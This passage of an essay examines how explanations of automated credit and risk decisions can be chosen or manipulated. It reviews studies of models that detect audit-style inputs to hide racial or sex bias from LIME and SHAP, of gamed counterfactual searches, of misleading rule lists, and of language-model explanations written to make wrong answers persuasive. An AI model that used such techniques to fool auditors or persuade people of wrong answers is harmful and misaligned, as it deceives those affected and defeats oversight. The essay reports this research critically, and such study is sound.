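Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model predicted diabetes risk for a 30-year-old. SHAP showed age raising the predicted risk, while their own method showed age lowering it. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when the person's age replaces other people's ages, whereas their method measures what one can infer about the prediction from the age. A patient who hears only "your age raised your risk" or "your age lowered your risk" can't tell which of these is meant, though an expert can distinguish them.

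The 86% figure is probably the most useful finding for a lender with something to hide. If even specialists have no agreed way to choose between methods, an auditor will struggle to show that the lender chose the wrong one.

### Equally accurate models

A regulator could prescribe the method, the comparison group and the number of reasons, and the lender would still choose the model. Suppose Ana's lender had drawn up two points tables that predicted missed payments equally well. This can easily happen if people with many recent applications also tend to have short credit histories, because the past data may not show which of the two matters. The first table is the one it uses. The second takes more points for a short history and fewer for recent applications:

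| Ana's shortfall against people who just passed | Table in use | Alternative table |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 5 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 5 |
| Income | −15 | −15 |
| **Total** | **45** | **45** |

Ana scores 560 with either table, and the lender refuses her. But with the alternative table, the letter would say that her credit history was too short, and an honest auditor who checked the letter against the model would find nothing wrong.

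Bordt and colleagues found such differences in real data. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their attributions could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On German credit data, the researchers took a typical person for whom two models had made the same decision and generated a varied set of counterfactual explanations for one of the models. Fewer than half also worked for the other model. On a breast cancer dataset, two models both made few errors, but one had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement and the other had none.

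Choosing between two equally accurate models is less convenient for a lender than choosing reasons separately for each applicant's letter, since the lender has to use one model for everyone. But it is harder to police. A regulator can forbid a lender to switch comparison groups between applicants, whereas a lender choosing between models can always say that it had to pick one.

### Choosing in order to deceive

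*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether someone could deliberately hide a model's bias from these two explanation methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP run a model on altered data, which often describe people who are very unlikely to exist. The researchers therefore built models that judged real defendants purely by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever the input looked artificial. In data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, an irrelevant feature replaced race as the top factor in LIME's explanations for every defendant tested, and in SHAP's for 84%. In German credit data, where the biased model judged people purely by sex, the same approach worked for 91% of people with LIME and 85% with SHAP.

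Counterfactual explanations can be manipulated in a similar way. Many programs look for the closest change by starting from the person's data and improving the result step by step, but this search can get stuck at a change that is far from the smallest. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness. They trained models on which the search found about equally demanding changes for two groups, so that an auditor would see equal treatment. But after a tiny adjustment to the starting data, such as adding half a year to a man's age, the search found much easier changes for the favoured group. The changes became 20 times smaller in the most extreme case, crime predictions for American communities, and roughly halved for men in the German credit data. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

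These models show what fraud can achieve, but they are weaker evidence of how much discretion an ordinary lender has. A lender would have to build one on purpose, and an examiner who read its code might well find the switch. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, did not need to tamper with the model. They wrote a program that searched past records for any statistic that would make a decision look reasonable. For example, it could report that people charged with a felony who have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely than average to reoffend. Each statement could use at most three facts, could not mention race, sex or age, and had to be statistically significant in the records of 4,937 past defendants. But the program tried every combination of facts, so it was bound to find some apparent patterns by chance.

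The researchers then used it to defend decisions about 1,235 other defendants. For 850 of them (69%), the researchers could justify both a high-risk and a low-risk rating. They could defend 92% of the COMPAS ratings, but also 88% of the ratings by a model that sorted people by race and 83% of random ratings.

A decider could use such statements to mislead people without saying anything false. But the statements in the experiment describe what happened to similar people in the past, not how the model reached its decision. American lenders must state factors they actually considered or scored, so they could not lawfully give most of these statements as principal reasons for a credit decision. Zhou and Joachims's result is therefore a strong argument against laws that accept any plausible justification, but a weaker one against laws that demand real causes.

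### Why an odd explanation doesn't prove a mistake

The explainer's freedom of choice also affects how much an applicant can prove with the explanation she gets. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that German researchers have shown that people can't use popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. The result, from Freiesleben, Meding and König's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), is narrower. They examine what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense, assuming that common sense is right.

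Suppose that, according to a counterfactual explanation, Ana would have got the loan with $50 less debt. It seems absurd to treat two such similar people differently, so one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the decision to lend to the imaginary person with less debt. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an implausible counterfactual explanation like this shows a mistaken decision somewhere near Ana's data, though not necessarily the decision about her. An implausible LIME explanation shows even less. If LIME suggests that asking for a bigger loan would have raised her chances, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her data, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Most models make some mistakes of this kind, so a lender could admit them and still refuse her.

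They argue that three other kinds of evidence should persuade a lender to reverse its decision by its own standards:

- The lender had false data about her, and the same model would accept her with the correct data.
- She has relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as years of rent paid on time.
- Equally good models disagree about her.

The last of these shows how the lender's freedom to choose a model can support the applicant's case. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, making different but equally reasonable technical choices each time, and 30 of the resulting models would lend to Ana. Those 30 are wrong about her if the data justify a refusal, and the other 70 are wrong if the data justify a loan, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.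 This assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, and that its data about her are accurate. To prevent cherry-picking, Freiesleben and colleagues want the alternative models drawn at random, without reference to the applicant's data.

All three kinds of evidence could help Ana show that she deserved more than 560 points, but none could help her show that the lender's cut-off of 600 was too high.

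Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a related result about how little a single explanation can limit which models a lender could be using. They start with all the models the lender might be using and keep only those that give Ana's score. Then they check which of these would also have produced her explanation. They call the explanation informative if the models that pass both tests are, as a group, less complex than those that pass the first.

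Explanations of complex models are often uninformative. Suppose Ana learns that she would have got the loan with $6,000 less debt. If the model could be any smooth function, she can't conclude that $7,000 less would also have worked, because the function might dip again in between. SHAP is similarly uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but becomes informative if the tree is small. The lender can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing something about the model. For example, if it guarantees that less debt never lowers a score, Ana knows that $7,000 less would have been enough too. The proofs behind these results cover every function a model could in principle compute. A real lender's model is probably much less erratic than the worst of these, but Ana can't know that unless the lender tells her.

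### Simpler models

One reply is that lenders should use models simple enough to leave the explainer little choice. Several results support this. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be weaker for simpler models. In a test on the crime data, Slack and colleagues found that cutting the neural network to about a quarter of its size made their manipulated counterfactuals much less effective, but lowered its accuracy from 80% to 72%. Letting the search change only 59 features instead of 99 also weakened the manipulation and barely reduced accuracy.

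Ana's lender uses a model that is about as simple as a credit model can be, yet it still leaves the lender a choice among four single-change explanations and several rankings. Because the model is simple, the lender can easily avoid making that choice by printing all five factors with Ana's points and letting her select. Bordt and colleagues expected much of their criticism not to apply to simple models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the two sides had opposing interests.

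### Methods fixed in advance

Some researchers build the explanation into the decision procedure instead of just holding the lender to one method. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients with clinical trials. A logic solver works out whether a patient is eligible, and the system also returns the steps of the derivation, its assumptions, and the conditions that would reverse the result. Since the decision and the explanation come from the same rules, nobody can invent a better-looking reason afterwards. But four separate changes would reverse a refusal like Ana's, so somebody would still have to decide whether to tell her about one of them or all four.

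Fixing the explanation method also leaves the lender free to compare methods beforehand and choose the one it prefers. If the method is public, the lender can adapt its model to that method, as Slack and colleagues did when they trained models against a known counterfactual search. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adapting models in another way, by training them so that different explanation tools agree. Developers can then control how much the tools disagree. This could spare applicants contradictory reasons, but an auditor who runs two tools on such a model can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

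A regulator could make such adaptation harder by choosing how to test the lender's model only after the lender has committed to it. Slack and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding random noise to the starting point of the search. The favoured group's advantage shrank from a factor of 20 to 1.2, although the models trained for this search were about 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary model.

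### Outsiders who can question the model

People outside the company depend much less on the explanation it selects if they can run their own cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues even call the company's explanations redundant in that situation, because an examiner can test the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who ran real defendants' data through the model that fooled LIME would have seen it sort the defendants by race, since it gave harmless answers only to artificial data.

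Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to have limited access of this kind too. Suppose Ana can prove that her three applications were quotes for a single car loan. A query with one application instead of three would return 590, showing her that this correction alone wouldn't get her the loan. If she also found an out-of-date debt that had lowered her score by 10 points, a query with both corrections would return exactly 600. Freiesleben and colleagues have proved that such evidence justifies a reversal if the lender's model is right, but they have not tested whether applicants can find the evidence.

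Zhou and Joachims tested what auditors can learn from a collection of decisions without querying the model. They first checked whether the official justifications were consistent by finding all the cases each one described and counting how many had the same result. This didn't clearly expose the racist model. The auditors then built their own justifications, which could mention race.

| How the decisions were made | Cases with the same result, official justifications | Cases with the same result, race allowed |
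|---|---|---|
| COMPAS ratings | 67% | 69% |
| Sorting by race | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect prediction of reoffending | 67% | 68% |
| At random | 50% | 50% |

Allowing race made a large difference only for the model that used race. The test simulated an extreme form of discrimination, and Zhou and Joachims warn that smaller differences would be hard to interpret. But this difference was the clearest sign of discrimination in their experiments, and the auditors could have found it without any explanation from the decider.

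Auditors who can neither query a model nor see enough of its decisions often build a stand-in that imitates it, and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation then depends on which stand-in the auditors build. A lender accused of discrimination could reply with another stand-in that gives an innocent explanation, so outsiders who have to guess at the model have too much freedom to choose an explanation, just as the lender does.

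## What people learn from short, contrastive and full explanations

The freedom to choose an explanation would matter less if people could tell when they had received a bad one. Researchers have tested what people get from different explanations of the same computer output, but they measure success in at least four ways:

- Preference: Ana likes one letter better than another.
- Trust: she believes that the lender's program works properly.
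- Understanding: she can correctly predict what would happen if her recent applications dropped off her record.
- Finding errors: she notices that the lender counted three quotes for one car loan separately, and disputes the count.

A person could prefer and trust a clear, confident letter explaining a decision, yet still be unable to predict or dispute anything after reading it. Some studies also measure understanding by asking people whether they feel they understand, which records how they rate the explanation but doesn't test what they learned from it.

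### Shorter explanations from robots

A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever doesn't bear on the difference between the two outcomes being compared, so it should be easier to take in than a full one. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested this with programs that choose their actions according to goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, a program takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with coffee in her office was out and that the program prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers using that one.

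The longer the full explanation, the more a contrastive one shortens it. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, also shortened robots' comparisons of two plans, though they evaluated the results with computed measures.

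Winikoff then surveyed people online and analysed the answers of 104 who passed checks for attention and consistency. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was just that it had a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but leaves out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that people disliked the answer because they had not been thinking about tossing. Like Ana's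 lender, the explainer had guessed the foil, and Winikoff proposes letting people state it themselves.

Contrast had a more consistent effect on trust. On a five-point scale, contrastive explanations raised median trust from 3.0 to 3.5 for the pancake robot and from 3.17 to 3.67 for the drone, compared with full explanations. But people didn't rate the contrastive explanations as better in quality, and they felt they understood more in only one of the six situations. Nobody had to predict what the robots would do next or find a mistake. The robots had behaved sensibly, so the extra trust was deserved, but the survey can't show whether people would have trusted a faulty robot less.

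Giving people an explanation didn't increase their trust. In two situations, people who got no explanation were more confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who got the full explanation. A lender that cared only about confidence in its decisions might conclude that it should explain very little.

Preferences also depend on the kind of reason an explanation gives. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 382 people rated explanations that other people had written for self-driving cars' behaviour, and they rated those that mentioned a purpose higher than counterfactual ones. Refused loan applicants may similarly want to know the purpose of a lender's rule, which they can't learn from being told what change in their data would have led to approval.

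### Contrasts that help people learn

Testing what people know gives different results from asking them for ratings. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues asked 101 people to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car. The researchers wrote four types of explanation for the car by hand and showed each person only one type. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz with four options per question, so guessing would have earned about 7.5 points.

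| Type of explanation | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the car acted as it did | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why it did not do something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What would happen if it acted differently | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What it was doing, without a reason | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The people who rated their explanations highest did not score highest on the quiz. Those who heard a contrastive explanation, which said why the self-driving car had not done something else, scored higher overall than those who heard an ordinary reason, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The contrastive group did reliably better on the ten questions about which road user had broken the rules and the ten about what the car would do next. The type of explanation mattered most in scenes with a collision or an emergency vehicle. Changes in people's trust in self-driving cars were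 almost unrelated to their quiz scores.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants explanations to help people hold a decider to account, but contrast may not account for the whole effect. For collisions and near misses, the researchers' template for contrastive explanations ended with an emphatic statement of the relevant road rule. This reminder may have helped people identify the rule-breaker. The collision template also included a statement of why the car was in the right. That was fair in scenes where another driver had caused the crash, but a company could use the same wording when its own car was to blame.

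Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict the right foil. Their 628 participants chose among seven kinds of exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The program recommended pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one began by saying that many people would choose resistance training, and then explained only why pilates was better for flexibility. The researchers had predicted this common mistake from other people's choices.

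Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the program's help, then another five alone. On four of the 14, the program recommended the wrong exercise.

| Help with the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the recommendation only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
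| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

Explanations that drew a contrast with the mistake people were predicted to make taught them reliably more than ordinary explanations did, though the gain was less than half a question out of five. The researchers tested people only minutes later, so it is unknown how long the gain lasted. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

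Contrastive explanations did not help people resist bad advice. When the program was wrong, people who received any kind of help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this was partly because the foil was also wrong, so the explanation drew attention to two poor choices and away from the correct one.

### Choosing what readers find relevant

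An explainer can also leave out whatever the reader would consider irrelevant. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with film reviews. Participants judged whether each of 20 reviews was positive or negative, with help from a program that was wrong about half of them. The attribution method LIME highlighted the words that influenced the program's guess. In the selective version, the researchers greyed out words that people would probably think irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie", but left them readable.

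In the first experiment, with 118 people, participants marked relevant words in a few reviews beforehand so that the researchers could fit the selection to each person. Compared with people who saw the ordinary highlighting, they found the program more helpful and felt they understood it better, but they didn't judge the reviews more accurately.

The second experiment had 161 new participants and defined relevance using input from the earlier ones. Among the new participants given randomly chosen reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced how often people followed the program's wrong guesses from 44.4% to 31.5%. Since half the guesses were wrong, these figures imply that people followed correct guesses about as often with selection as without it (roughly 95% against 94%). Selection had made people better at telling when the program was wrong, not just more suspicious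 of it.

The rest of the new participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, and selection didn't help them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the set of reviews, because people's mistakes in the first experiment had been concentrated on two of them. That is plausible, but it means the best result in favour of selection comes from about 80 people and depends on which reviews they saw. In every version, people with selective explanations felt they understood the program better, whether or not they judged the reviews better.

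Selection probably helped because readers know more about film reviews than the program does. When the program was wrong, greying out odd words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 36% to 44%. But the greyed words had influenced the program. If the word "this" pushed it towards calling a review negative, that was a fault, and the selective version made it harder to notice. Someone who wants a correct judgement about a film may not mind, but a refused applicant would mind very much if the lender's program had used her choice of shop and the letter left that out because most people consider shops irrelevant to credit.

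Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used nearly the same principle of selection to deceive people. They built a program for bail decisions that relied partly on race and gender. They had software write a short list of rules that would reproduce most of the program's decisions. The software had to leave out race and gender, which readers would object to, and favour factors readers would expect, such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice who saw this list were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program as those who saw its real rules.

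The list could match the decisions so well because other facts about defendants can reveal their race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it reproduces every decision. An examiner who only checked whether a lender's explanation predicted its decisions could therefore miss discrimination.

The two experiments are compatible. Readers of film reviews could compare the explanation with the review itself and with their own knowledge of English. The bail experts had nothing to compare the list of rules with, so they could not supply any troubling fact it left out.

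### What people miss in a full account

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported experiments that suggest showing people the whole model is less promising than many researchers had assumed. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model that used either two facts about each flat or eight. Some people saw the model's formula, with the dollar value of each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how much of the model they saw.

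In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. They also said they were a little more confident in it than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

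The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants gave the same result. The people given the most information, all eight facts and their values, did worst at guessing the model's predictions.

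Later experiments in the series changed the interpretation. In the third, people estimated the prices of all the flats before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for people who saw a note pointing out that a flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the formula had probably distracted people from the unusual flat, and not that knowing how a model works makes people worse at judging it.

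Later research suggests that the early hopes for explanations were too optimistic. Lai and colleagues cite several studies in which people who saw explanations were more likely to follow a program's wrong predictions than people who saw the predictions alone. Buçinca and colleagues report that giving people time to form their own view first had reduced this problem in earlier research, but in their own experiment, people who had already chosen an exercise still gave in to wrong recommendations 59% of the time. They suspect that people are especially persuaded by explanations of why their own answer is worse.

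The experiments with flats suggest that Ana might overlook the one line that matters in the full points table, even though the table would let her calculate her score. The best remedy in those experiments was to keep the formula and add a note about what was unusual. A lender could likewise send the table with a note about the higher cut-off. Such a note is itself a selection of causes, so the experiments suggest that full accounts and short explanations work better together than alone.

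### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people answers to questions in fields such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Some answers came with ordinary explanations, and some were wrong but came with explanations designed to make them convincing. The researchers varied the style of reasoning, kind of evidence, tone and layout.

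People trusted the wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as the answers with honest explanations. The most effective deceptions resembled a careful expert's writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the field's usual kind of reasoning. People were easier to mislead on harder questions, and easier to mislead in medicine and business than in law or mathematics. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable.

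Most participants based their trust on the explanation rather than on what they knew about the facts or the program. Their trust in each answer depended mainly on the current explanation. Earlier explanations had little effect, although trust gradually fell if participants kept catching bad ones. Ana gets only one letter, so she cannot become more cautious in this way.

Fan and colleagues mainly measured trust, which is a weaker result than showing that people act on a false explanation. Their persuasive explanations also supported wrong answers. Readers can sometimes discover that an answer is wrong by checking it, but both reasons in Ana's letter are true.

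### From the laboratory to a refused loan

Some of these results conflict, most obviously on whether a better explanation helps people catch mistakes. Selective explanations helped with randomly chosen film reviews, but contrastive ones didn't help with exercises. A likely reason is that people can find a program's mistake only if they know something it got wrong. Anyone fluent in English can judge a film review, but people working alone chose the right exercise only about 30% of the time. Persuasive explanations also worked best on hard questions, which fits this explanation.

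If this is right, Ana has a good chance of noticing how the lender counted her applications when the letter states the number, but she could not learn that the cut-off had changed, however carefully she read the letter.

Laboratory tasks differ from Ana's situation, so it is hard to predict how large any effect would be for her. Most participants were deciding whether to follow a program's advice, as the loan officer who reviews her case does. Ana can't overrule the program, but she can dispute the data, pay off debt, wait or try another lender. Few of these experiments measured anything similar. Participants also judged other people's flats and exercise plans for a small payment. Someone who needs a loan has far more reason to read an explanation closely, but may also be upset or short of time.

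The experiments are better evidence that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have learned from it, since this result appeared with cars, exercises and film reviews. The same is probably true of refused applicants. A lender therefore can't show that its letters work by reporting that customers find them clear, and a regulator shouldn't accept satisfaction surveys as proof.

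None of the studies here combines affected people, real stakes and a decision-maker with an interest in the outcome. The people in John-Mathews's experiment only imagined that a bank had refused them, and the student borrowers who received emails about their credit scores had not just been refused a loan. Lakkaraju and Bastani, like Fan and colleagues, studied explainers who wanted to deceive, but their participants had nothing at stake.

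A regulator could fill this gap by having a lender randomly send refused applicants one of three letters. The first would give the two main reasons in the lender's own wording. The second would add the applicant's score, the cut-off and any recent change to the cut-off. The third would add the full points table. A few weeks later, researchers could test whether applicants knew what would happen if they applied again. They could then track how many corrected a real error in their file, and how many got a loan there or elsewhere. They should count valid corrections separately from complaints, since fewer complaints need not mean better-informed applicants.
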